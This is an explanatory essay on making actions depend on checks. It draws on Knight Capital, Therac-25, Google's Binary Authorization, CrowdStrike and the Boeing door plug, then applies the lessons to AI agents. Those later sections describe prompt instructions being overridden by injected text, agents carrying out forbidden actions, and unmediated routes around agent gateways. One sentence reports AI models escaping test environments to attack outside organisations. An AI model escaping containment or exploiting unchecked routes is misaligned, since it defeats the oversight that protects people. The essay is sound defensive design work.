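On the morning of 1 August 2012, eight months after the rule came fully into force, a software error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight was a large broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

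Knight used a program called SMARS to split a customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

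In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders went to the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter to stop it, Power Peg sent millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff couldn't tell what was wrong, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

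Knight had checks in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched orders internally, and all three could catch mistaken orders. But orders passed through these checks before reaching SMARS, and the 212 customer orders were correct. SMARS created the bad orders afterwards, and Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the market. A price limit applied at that stage, but it didn't cover orders, such as these 212, that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

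Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares. The limit might have helped, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. A firm-wide limit would have been much higher, but even a hypothetical one of $500 million would have stopped SMARS in less than four minutes. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

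None of this showed up in Knight's paperwork. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff assessed the firm's checks and decided that they complied. But the staff had mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS went wrong. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not check whether its systems could send other mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the checks did comply. He hadn't noticed the difference, but he believed that the checks complied and would have signed the correct wording too.

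Competition doesn't explain this failure very well. Knight may have been in a hurry to join the new programme on its first day, but a second technician could have compared the eight servers without much delay, and by skipping this check the firm risked losing far more than it could save. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so a larger fine would hardly have made the firm more eager to avoid such a disaster. Nor can a penalty make a firm weigh a risk it hasn't noticed, and Knight's managers didn't know the danger was there.

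Knight had not built what the rule required, so the case is not fair evidence that the rule's design had failed. The SEC charged Knight with lacking both a check immediately before orders reached the market and an automatic limit for the whole firm. But the case shows how long a broker can go without such checks. Knight had passed its own reviews, and the missing checks became obvious only after it had lost the money.

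### What the rule ended and what it left

The rule made it illegal for a broker to offer naked access on any US exchange, so careful brokers no longer had to compete with firms that could lawfully sell it. It did not ensure that every broker installed the checks properly, and it let brokers choose their own limits.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, publishes summaries of the failings it finds. The 2025 edition of its *Market Access Rule* lists brokers that had not set limits on orders to some alternative trading systems, including ones that trade bonds. Some orders could evidently still reach a market without the required checks fourteen years after the rule took effect.

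Other brokers had the checks but exempted certain types of order from them. The 2025 edition gives the example of orders to trade at the closing price, within a set limit. The 2026 edition of FINRA's *Market Access Rule* adds other types, including aggressively priced orders, which seem especially unwise to exempt from a price check. A trader can bypass the checks just by choosing an exempt type of order. Some brokers had also let a trading venue set their limits, despite the requirement of exclusive control. In 2025 FINRA described this only for bonds and similar securities on alternative trading systems, but in 2026 it included exchanges and orders in general. FINRA doesn't say how many brokers were at fault in either year, so the longer list may mean that the problems spread or only that FINRA described them more fully.

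Both editions also describe brokers that let staff raise a customer's limit during the day without approval, or that had no way to make sure temporary increases ended. Some checks are only soft stops, which hold an order until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA accepts these if staff write down their reasons and a supervisor reviews them separately. Soft stops still depend on somebody paying attention. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed warnings of this kind before placing a huge order by mistake.

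A limit that is far too high may be the hardest of these failings to notice, because the check still runs on every order and appears to work. If a broker sets a $1 billion limit for a customer that normally trades $1 million a day, the faulty program in the SEC's example could send all $720 million of its orders without exceeding the limit.

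## Placing the check where the action depends on it

Stock exchanges don't have to refuse orders that skipped a broker's checks, so the checks happen only if the broker's own systems call them.

The designer of a check can leave it to the actor, meaning the person or program that wants to take the action, to call the check. If the actor forgets, the action goes ahead unchecked. The designer can instead make the action impossible until the check has passed, so that an actor who forgets the check cannot act and soon finds out why.

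### The script and the server

Many programmers keep a script on their own machine that tests their code before they send it to the repository, the shared store from which the company builds its product. The script catches mistakes within minutes. But a programmer controls their own machine, so they can turn the script off or never install it, and the repository will still receive the code.

A company can instead configure the server that holds the repository to refuse any change that a second engineer has not approved. *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues at Google, notes that widely used services such as GitHub and GitLab already offer this setting. A programmer can still write whatever she likes, but unreviewed code stays on her machine, and nothing on that machine controls the server's decision. It makes sense to have both checks, since the script gives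 quick feedback and the server guarantees that a second engineer has approved the change.

But the server protects only the repository. If engineers can also start programs directly on the machines that serve customers, they can run code that never went through the repository. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* gives the example of someone in a hurry who bypasses testing this way. If the harm comes from running a program, the check has to be enforced where programs start running.

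### A component on the only route

One way to make an action depend on a check is to put the check in a component that every request must pass through. Spradlin and colleagues explain this with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. A controller receives each request to start a program and passes it to a worker machine, which runs the program. The designer configures the controller to reject any program that lacks proof of review and testing, and then configures the workers to accept requests only from the controller. If the designer forgets to configure the workers, anyone who can reach one directly can bypass the check.

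If a controller is hard to modify, the designer can put a separate checking component, called a proxy, in front of it. The controller must accept requests only from the proxy, or people can bypass the check.

The check also has to come late enough. Knight Capital's checks ran before its faulty program created the bad orders, so the checks couldn't catch them. The safest place for a check is immediately before the action. Even there, it works only if the designer has found every other route to the action, which is a large task.

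### Custody of the credential

Many actions require a credential, such as a password, a signing key or a certificate that proves who is making a request. A designer can give this credential to the checker and never to the actor. The actor then sends its request to the checker. If the request is acceptable, the checker uses the credential to carry out the action and returns the result. Similarly, if only a hotel's desk clerk has the key to the safe, guests who walk around the desk still can't open it.

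This placement makes forgotten routes less dangerous, because a person who finds one still lacks the credential. Its weakness is that the credential can be copied. If an engineer pasted the password into an old script, anyone who finds the script can bypass the checker.

Spradlin and colleagues apply the idea to the system that builds and signs a company's software. Programmers often need to run their own commands during a build, and a malicious command could steal the signing key. They therefore recommend running those commands in a separate environment without access to the key. A trusted program outside that environment signs the finished software.

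In the invented case of the AI developer, the attestation requirement didn't cover an employee who copies the model to rented computers. Custody could help here. Suppose the developer stores the model only in encrypted form, and a key service releases the decryption key to one of the company's serving machines after verifying that machine's attestation. A copy of the encrypted file is then useless on a rented computer. The protection is weaker once the key is released, because someone who controls the serving machine might copy the decrypted model from its memory. The trusted base also grows to include the engineers who run the key service.

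### A physical interlock

An interlock physically prevents one thing from happening until another is in place. A microwave oven's interlock keeps it from running with the door open. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is the best-known example of what can happen when a manufacturer relies on software instead.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays, and a turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each. An older model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and protective circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for protection in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all the older hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) described this as a growing trend among companies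 that thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or trusted software more. The 11 Therac-25 machines in use gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program missed any correction made during that time. Another part registered the change, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed set for X-rays. The software apparently had no check for this mismatch, and the screen showed that the treatment settings had been "verified" and that the beam was ready. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who had been prescribed 180 rads, received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months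 later.

After the overdose, the machine made only a soft stop. It displayed an unexplained error message, reported that the dose had been too low, and let the operator continue by pressing one key. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed it, and the patient felt a second shock. Three weeks later, the same error killed another patient at the same hospital.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Leveson and Turner reported that Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual edits to the treatment settings. Their edits triggered the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so it did no harm beyond a blown fuse.

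This is close to a natural experiment, with the same error in two machines and injuries only in the one without independent circuits. The machines differed in other ways, but the circuits directly explain why the Therac-20's beam stayed off. Because the circuits prevented injuries, nobody investigated the fuses and the error stayed hidden. Meanwhile, AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in a machine that lacked the circuits. When a hard stop repeatedly blocks an action, that may be the only sign of a serious fault, so someone should find out why.

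AECL first proposed to correct the software and add some hardware protection. Then, in January 1987, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that it could not rely on software alone. According to Leveson and Turner, it required a hardware interlock to ensure that the turntable was in the right position before the beam came on. Such an interlock doesn't depend on finding every programming error, because it senses the turntable's position directly.

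Interlocks suit conditions that a simple device can sense. A switch can detect the position of a turntable, but not whether ten days of testing were thorough. Not every hardware device is independent of the software, either. In *The Therac-25*, written three decades after the accidents, Leveson noted that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. If the same program runs the machine and the backup, one mistake can disable both.

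### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google uses both the route and the credential in Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the internal system that runs Google's software across its data centres. BAB is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or an intruder with an employee's password, from running a program that can access users' data. Google described BAB in a document last updated in May 2024.

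The process starts with review, in which at least one engineer other than the author must approve most changes to Google's source code. The owners of a system must also approve changes to it. Changes to settings go through the same review, since they can make a harmless program dangerous. Google often can't apply the same controls to every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it uses.

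A central system then builds the program in an environment that the engineers requesting the build can't alter. It produces a signed record of the source code, the other components, the build settings and a digital fingerprint of the finished program. This record lets BAB link the program to the reviewed code.

Each service, such as an e-mail or payment service, has a policy that lists which code may run under its name. By default, the program must come from code in the approved repository, its settings must have gone through review, and Google must be able to trace the program to source code that people can read. Changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review.

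To start a program, an employee sends a request to Borg's central controller. The controller consults BAB, which compares the program and its build record with the service's policy. If either fails to meet the policy, the controller refuses to start the program, even if the employee has permission to start programs for that service. Otherwise, the controller starts it and issues a certificate, which the program uses to prove its identity to other Google services. The employee can't get the data just by running the program elsewhere, because it would have no certificate. When Google introduced BAB publicly in 2019, it called this a move from trusting a job's identity, and the people who could use that identity, to trusting specific reviewed code.

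When a check of this kind finds a violation in an audit, or dry run, it records the problem but lets the program start. Under enforcement, it prevents the program from starting. Continuous checking covers programs that are already running. BAB checks these at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a program no longer complies.

Continuous checking, as Google describes it, only notifies people. That makes it misleading to list audit, enforcement and continuous checking in order of increasing security, as Kosli, a company that sells compliance software, does. Without enforcement, a bad program would run until the next check and then until someone acted. Enforcement alone would miss programs that were acceptable when they started but later broke a new rule. Continuous checking finds those, as well as programs that started without the normal check during an emergency.

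Google lets services without access to sensitive data use looser BAB policies, and a few others can opt out of enforcement if they justify it. Some policies turn BAB off entirely. Google also uses different controls for some machine-learning development, because engineers change the code too often for a person to review each version before it runs. An AI developer copying BAB might therefore find it easier to apply to released models than to daily experiments.

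Introducing BAB took organizational work as well as software. Most teams at Google already shared a repository, build system and deployment system, and were used to code review. Before making any changes mandatory, Google asked a few service owners who would benefit from BAB to volunteer. It then set up a team to manage the change and found someone in each product group to take responsibility for it.

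Google started with dry runs, which logged problems without interrupting any services. But *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that this left the operations team spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically uses a short dry run to check that the rules are correct and then starts enforcing them.

Refusals also have to be understandable. Spradlin and colleagues describe an early version of Google's policy language that let engineers write very flexible rules but could not show them how to fix a rejected program. Google replaced it with a much more limited language that had better error messages. The change probably made the check safer as well as more pleasant to use, since people who can't understand a refusal have more reason to ask for an exemption.

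These accounts all come from Google or its employees, and they don't include figures for how many programs BAB has refused, how many services have opted out, or how many attacks it has prevented. They are good evidence that a very large company can make running a program depend on a check, but they don't measure how much safer this made Google.

### AI agents that call tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model's tools are the operations available to it, such as editing a file or sending an e-mail. A company that doesn't want its agent to delete customer records can say so in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Like the script on the programmer's machine, this leaves the check to the actor.

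Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that prompt instructions meet none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. A check written into the prompt isn't always invoked, because the model may not follow the instruction. It isn't tamper-proof, because the instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the e-mails and web pages the agent reads, any of which may contain text that overrides it. It isn't verifiable, because nobody can examine a large neural network and establish that it will always obey.

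Developers can train models to give some instructions priority over other text. Li and colleagues gave this training partial credit for making the instruction harder to bypass, but not for the other two requirements. A prompt instruction is still worth having if it makes the agent attempt fewer harmful actions, but it can't be the only thing preventing them.

An external policy point enforces rules outside the model, after the model chooses an action and before software carries it out. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one that several agents can share. The system pauses each action an agent chooses and writes a standard description that includes which agent chose it, what it would do and what data it would use. The policy point first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on using a particular tool. It then looks for protected data that the agents have read earlier.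 If these steps don't settle the matter, it assesses what the action means, and it can allow, block or alter the action or refer it for further review. The system keeps the rules and records outside the agents.

The shared records help detect harm that no single step reveals. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it in a budget report, and a sales agent prepares to send the report to a customer. Each action looks ordinary, and the sales agent may not have information about where the figures came from. The policy point can trace them to the payroll data because the earlier actions also passed through it.

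On a public set of 1,220 test cases, the system caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. About one unsafe action in 29 got through, even though the policy point examined them all. These results come from the developers' own tests, and the system covers only actions that pass through it. Credential custody could help with actions that bypass it. If the policy point held the only password to the customer database, an agent that reached the database another way still couldn't delete anything.

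In October 2026, Li and colleagues also published a study of how much protection coding agents have in practice. These agents write and run software on a programmer's computer, where they manage files, programs and network connections much as an operating system does. The study compared them with 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. The researchers judged that 11 had carried over to agents essentially unchanged and 65 were missing. Another 26 were weakened, with protection depending on the model's cooperation or on a check that didn't cover every route. The remaining 14 worked differently enough that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied.

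The missing mechanisms were mostly protections, such as limits on resources and records that the agent can't change. Of the 11 mechanisms that had carried over, only four were protections, and all four worked at the boundary between the agent and the computer, not inside the agent.

The researchers tested their judgements of 25 of the 116 mechanisms by running 13 experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched 16 of the judgements, made seven more precise and changed two from missing to weakened. The count of 65 already includes those changes. It is better read as a reasoned estimate than as a measurement, because 84 of the 116 judgements rest only on the researchers' own analysis, and the experiments used one language model and particular versions of the agents.

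A check outside the model is necessary but not enough. A check built into one tool covers only that tool, so an agent with several tools needs a check that covers them all. Good behaviour can also hide a missing check. In one experiment, the model had to update a file that someone else had just edited. It preserved the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, although most of the tools did not force it to. A company that saw only those results might conclude that it had a safeguard.

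### Questions to ask about any check

These questions help to show where a check sits and how much the action really depends on it.

- **What happens if everyone forgets the check?** If the action still goes ahead, the actor is calling the check. A safe way to find out is to request a harmless test action without the check and see whether the system refuses it.
- **Who can turn it off?** A programmer can turn off a script on her own machine. If the people under pressure to act can also change the check's settings, it will probably give way when they most want it to.
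- **Who holds the credential, and for how long?** A checker that uses the credential itself can examine every action. A checker that hands it over may have no further say until the credential expires.
- **Does the check examine the thing itself or a report about it?** An interlock on the Therac-25's turntable would have sensed its actual position. The word "verified" on the screen came from the program that had made the mistake.
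- **What can still go wrong after the check has passed?** Knight's customer orders were correct when the firm checked them, and its own software created the bad orders afterwards.
- **Does a failed check stop the action or notify someone?** If it only notifies someone, find out who that is, how quickly they have to respond and whether they have the power to stop the action.

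## Finding every route to the action and testing that none is open

A check placed immediately before an action does not stop people who reach the action by another route. Before claiming complete mediation, a designer needs a list of those routes and evidence that each is blocked when approval is missing.

### The route inventory

It helps to define the action by its effect, because a definition based on the usual procedure leaves out anyone who gets the same effect another way. In the invented case, "anyone outside the evaluation team gets answers from the model, or the model acts on a system outside the evaluation" is a better definition than "launching a model through the release tool". It covers an engineer who copies the model to a spare machine and asks it questions, even if nobody had thought of that route.

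The designer can then work backwards from the effect. To answer a question, a model needs a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces), a machine that can run them, and a connection to whoever is asking. The developer can list every place that stores the weights, every machine with suitable chips, and every account that can load the weights onto those machines. It should also ask the on-call engineers, who know how people restore a broken service in practice.

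Each route on the list is covered, open or unknown, and it's safest to treat an unknown route as open. Someone then has to close each open route or accept it in writing, with a reason and a review date. The invented developer's list might look like this.

| Route | What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Planned launches need an attestation, but the crash-recovery script loads whatever is on the disk | Make the script use the same check |
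| Internal use | Staff use new models weeks before launch | Require an attestation for everyone outside training and evaluation |
| Partner previews | Two customers get early access through the demonstration server | Close the server until it has the same check |
| Fine-tuned variants | The machines accept any retrained version of an approved model | Treat each version as a new model |
| Released weights | Anyone with upload rights can publish the file | Require an attestation before the file leaves the company's storage |
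| Test environments | Evaluators have to run the model before it has passed | Accept, with no internet access and few users |

Internal use is easy to leave off the list of routes because people don't call it a launch, and it may not count as one under the law either. But an employee can misuse a dangerous model just as a customer can. Weights that will be released need an early check, because the developer can't undo a mistake once the file is public and people can run it on machines the developer doesn't control.

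The developer can't close the last route, because evaluating a model requires running it before it has been evaluated. The route is still unsafe, since the OpenAI models that attacked outside organisations in 2026 broke out of test environments. It therefore needs containment instead of an approval.

The list goes out of date whenever the company opens a data centre, starts a product or gives a new team access to the weights. One remedy is to make updating the list part of each change, so that nobody can connect a new group of machines until someone has added its route and recorded a decision about it.

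### An update that did not count as a release

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world, 8.5 million of them according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late for the machines that had already received it.

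CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two classes of update. The first was a new version of the program, which the company calls the sensor. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on each new version, then released it to its own computers, to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second class, Rapid Response Content, specified what suspicious behaviour the existing sensor should look for. CrowdStrike checked this content with an automated validator, then sent it to customers without a staged release.

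Code updates and content updates both change what the sensor does on a customer's machine. CrowdStrike stressed that the content is configuration data, not code, which is true and may help explain why it had its own, lighter procedure. But a company that had defined the action as "changing how the sensor behaves" would have put both kinds of update on one list, and the list would have shown that content updates had no staged release.

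CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of detection rule that had 21 fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read a value for it. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had passed the rule because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

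The update had therefore passed a check that gave the wrong result. If CrowdStrike had released it in stages, the first few machines would have crashed and the company could have stopped the release without having to understand the fault. The exemption had a purpose, since this content responds to new attacks and customers are exposed while they wait for it. CrowdStrike has nevertheless added stages, with a waiting period after each one, so it evidently decided that some delay was acceptable.

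### An inspection that nobody triggered

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that the four bolts that should have secured the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

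Boeing workers had taken out the bolts and opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier could replace five damaged rivets beside it. Boeing required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection, but nobody made one. The record would have cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps for putting the part back and required a new inspection. Someone closed the plug without the bolts on 19 September, when none of the staff allowed to do that job were on duty.

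The next day an inspector gave the final signature on work that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that this meant checking that the steps in the paperwork were signed, not looking at the aircraft. By then wall panels covered the plug. Nobody had recorded the opening, so the paperwork didn't call for a closing inspection and looked complete.

The NTSB never established who opened the plug or why there was no record. Some people at the factory knew the rule, since a message about the job on 17 September had said that any removal would need a record first. But the instructions for deciding when to make one were more than 50 pages long and had been involved in 16 compliance problems between 2018 and 2023. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. Improving those would presumably produce more records, but the inspection would still depend on a worker remembering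 to ask for it.

Boeing's proposed redesign removes some of that dependence. It adds two devices that hold the plug in place even without the bolts. Workers can't fit the wall panels unless the devices are engaged, whether or not they know about removal records. In May 2025 Boeing was working towards certification and expected to build the devices into new aircraft in 2026.

### What a coverage figure counts

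Even after the inventory is finished, the percentage of routes that are checked can settle little, because the count of routes may be wrong. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system with a gateway that checks what AI agents do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call tools. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 routes. Son then rebuilt the test that lists the routes, counted 59, and withdrew the claim.

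| Kind of route | Total | Through the gateway | Not through it, but no check needed, according to Son | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **All routes** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

Coverage is 73% of all routes, or 88% excluding the ten that need no check. It is 100% for the functions and tools, which is the narrower claim Son now makes. These figures are all correct, but the names of the six open routes, which include storing data, fetching it and sending messages, are more useful. Anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know which programs can make those calls and what they could do with them.

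Whether a route needs a check also depends on what the designer wants to prevent. Five of the ten exempt routes only read information, so they are harmless if the aim is to stop an agent from changing something, but they may need checks if the agent must not learn certain things.

Son's recount is more believable because it goes against the author's interest, but it is still one person's test of their own system, and Son reports no trial by outside attackers. The count also doesn't measure how reliably the check blocks dangerous calls. In Son's trial of 37 dangerous tool calls, the gateway examined all of them but let seven through.

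Some organisations measure coverage by traffic instead. If 999 of a developer's 1,000 launches last year went through the check, coverage was 99.9%. But somebody may have made the remaining launch through the recovery script because the model hadn't passed. People who want to avoid a check will use whichever route is open, so last year's traffic is a poor guide to how much they will use that route in future.

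A percentage is useful for tracking progress on a long list, as long as nobody treats 98% as nearly safe. It also leaves out the routes that nobody has found. A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose two teams make separate lists, and one finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%, so its 15 routes are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. The teams have found 23 between them, which suggests that about two are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because a route that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

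### Asking for a refusal

The most direct way to test a route is to try to get something unapproved through it. The hypothetical developer could make a harmless dummy model with no attestation and try to load it by every route on the list. Each attempt should fail, then succeed when repeated with a valid attestation and nothing else changed. Without the second attempt, the developer couldn't rule out that the first failed for another reason, such as a mistyped file name.

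Many organisations test only that approved actions work, not that unapproved ones are blocked. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) show what this can miss in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*. They studied AI agents that operate devices such as cameras and door locks. The agents followed written instructions that mixed practical tips with rules, such as getting every resident's consent before turning on a camera. The researchers deleted each clause in turn and left it out if the agent could still do the permitted tasks. This removed about 95% to 98% of the clauses, depending on the model.

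The researchers then made requests that differed from permitted ones in only one way, such as involving a resident who had not consented. With the full instructions, four AI models carried out 38 of 432 forbidden actions. With the shortened instructions, they carried out 265. The consent rules had looked unnecessary because everyone in the original tests had consented. When the researchers added a check outside the model, immediately before the action, the models carried out no forbidden actions. However, one of the four then completed too few of the permitted tasks to meet the study's standard.

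CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap. All 12 automated test cases the company ran on the new type of rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so none could detect that the value was missing.

A refusal test should also check whether the action happened, not only whether the system reported a refusal. Zhan and colleagues used a separate program to observe whether the forbidden action had happened. After the system reports that it has refused to load the dummy model, somebody should try asking the model a question.

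### What a thousand refusals prove

Suppose the developer makes 1,000 random attempts to load an unapproved model, and the system refuses every one. If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. For any large number of trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

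Even for accidents, 0.3% may be too high. A system that handles 100,000 unapproved requests a day could let through almost 300 of them and still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a bypass.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the system will get. Zhan and colleagues' 432 trials are less informative than they sound, because they consist of 36 different forbidden requests, each made three times in the same words to each of four models. A small sample can also easily miss a rare fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration ordered inspections of 171 Boeing 737-9s after the door-plug accident, and inspectors found the bolts in place on every other aircraft they examined. If Boeing had inspected 20 of the 171 at random beforehand, it would have had only about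 a 12% chance of picking the faulty one.

The 0.3% means very little against someone who is trying to get through. Suppose there are 50 routes, one of them is open, and random requests take it once in 100,000 times. A thousand random trials have about a 1% chance of touching it, but an adversary who knows about it will use it and succeed every time. The developer would do much better to run 50 trials, one on each route. These would find the opening if the route is on the list and the refusal doesn't depend on some further condition.

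To find routes that aren't on the list, the developer needs people who are good at finding them and have enough time, access and reward to try properly. If they find none, the developer should report the details of the attempt, such as that four skilled people with ordinary staff accounts found nothing in three weeks, rather than a percentage, which can't honestly be derived from that result.

### Comparing actions with approvals

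Refusal tests try only the routes that somebody thought of. Reconciliation, which compares the actions that took place with the approvals issued, can reveal a route that nobody thought of. The invented developer could scan all its machines every night, list the models running on them, and look for an attestation for each. A model without an attestation got there by a bypass, and the investigation can start from that machine. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) sets the standard for AI agents that every observed effect must match exactly one approved action in the log, and every approved and executed action must match one observed effect.

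The list of actions has to come from a source other than the check. If the release tool writes the only record of launches, a launch that avoids the tool also avoids the record, so the list of launches will still match the list of checks. Zhan and colleagues point out that with agents, too, logs from the normal route look the same whether the system is safe or someone is bypassing it unseen.

Boeing could have noticed that a removal record was missing by checking the repair order for the rivets. Replacing the rivets required opening the plug, so the order should have had a removal record attached. The inspector told the NTSB that a quality inspector should have looked for one when Boeing created the order. Comparing removal records with inspections would have revealed nothing wrong, because the plug appeared in neither.

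Reconciliation finds a bypass only after somebody has used it. A nightly scan may catch the problem before anyone has done much harm with a model on an internal server, but it would come too late for published weights.

### Analysing the code and proving coverage

Software has an advantage over aircraft factories because another program can examine every path through the code, including paths no test has taken. This is called static analysis. In 2002, Linux developers were adding hooks, or calls to a security check, at many points in the core of the operating system. That year, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger used static analysis to find out whether a hook came before every sensitive operation.

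Their method gave each file or other protected object a label. An object started as "unchecked", and passing a hook changed it to "checked". Sensitive operations were supposed to accept only checked objects, so the analysis reported any path by which an unchecked one could reach them. It found several possible weaknesses, and the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one. People still had to decide which operations were sensitive, and the analysis would give no warning about any they left out. The method is also limited to the code it examines. In the invented case, it might find the crash-recovery script, but it wouldn't find an employee with a copy of the model on a rented computer.

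A formal proof goes further and shows mathematically that a system can't do something, given certain assumptions. Metere proposes a way to prove that an AI agent stays within a declared list of powers, such as reading files or contacting a particular website. One part of the method analyses the scripts that the agent can run. Another rejects any tool call that needs an undeclared power. A third searches every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length. With ten declared powers and eight calls, there are about 214 million sequences, few enough for a computer to check them all.

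Metere's proof doesn't require the AI model to behave well, which is a great strength, since nobody knows how to prove that it will. It does assume that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call, that the analysis of the scripts misses nothing, and that the log correctly records every effect. The first assumption is complete mediation, so the proof assumes, and can't establish, that every route passes through the check. The design in Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) checks agents at seven points in their work, and Tallam similarly acknowledges that its coverage is argued from the structure of the system and not formally proved.

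Such a proof is still useful because it replaces an intractable question about everything a model might do with a smaller one about whether any call can avoid interception. The developer can add that question to the route inventory and test it like any other entry. The developer has to keep testing it, because an engineer who gives the agent a second network connection can break the assumption that every call is intercepted without changing any code the proof covers.

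## Tying the approval to the exact thing that was checked

Suppose the invented developer has covered every route, so its machines refuse any model without an attestation. The product manager can still launch an unevaluated model if the machines accept another model's attestation. Perhaps the evaluators approved a model on Monday, an engineer retrained it on Tuesday, and the new version went out on Wednesday under the same name. Or perhaps somebody attached last year's approval to this year's model. In both cases the machines received an attestation as required, but nobody had evaluated the model that customers are using.

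### The gap between the check and the action

A program can check something and then act on the result after the thing has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An AI agent can make the same mistake if it reads a settings file, finds it harmless, and installs it a minute later, after an attacker has replaced it.

Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) built 66 realistic tasks to study such gaps in AI agents. They tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, watching for changes to what the agent had checked, and combining tools so that less could happen between steps. Together, these reduced the rate of vulnerabilities from 12% to 8%, which is useful but leaves two-thirds of the problem. A stronger remedy is to make an approval valid only for the exact item that the evaluators checked.

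### An approval that fits only one item

The approval first needs a reliable way to identify the item, such as a cryptographic fingerprint. This fingerprint, also called a hash or digest, is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string, while changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. A name like "version 4 final" does not reliably identify a file, because anyone can give that name to any file.

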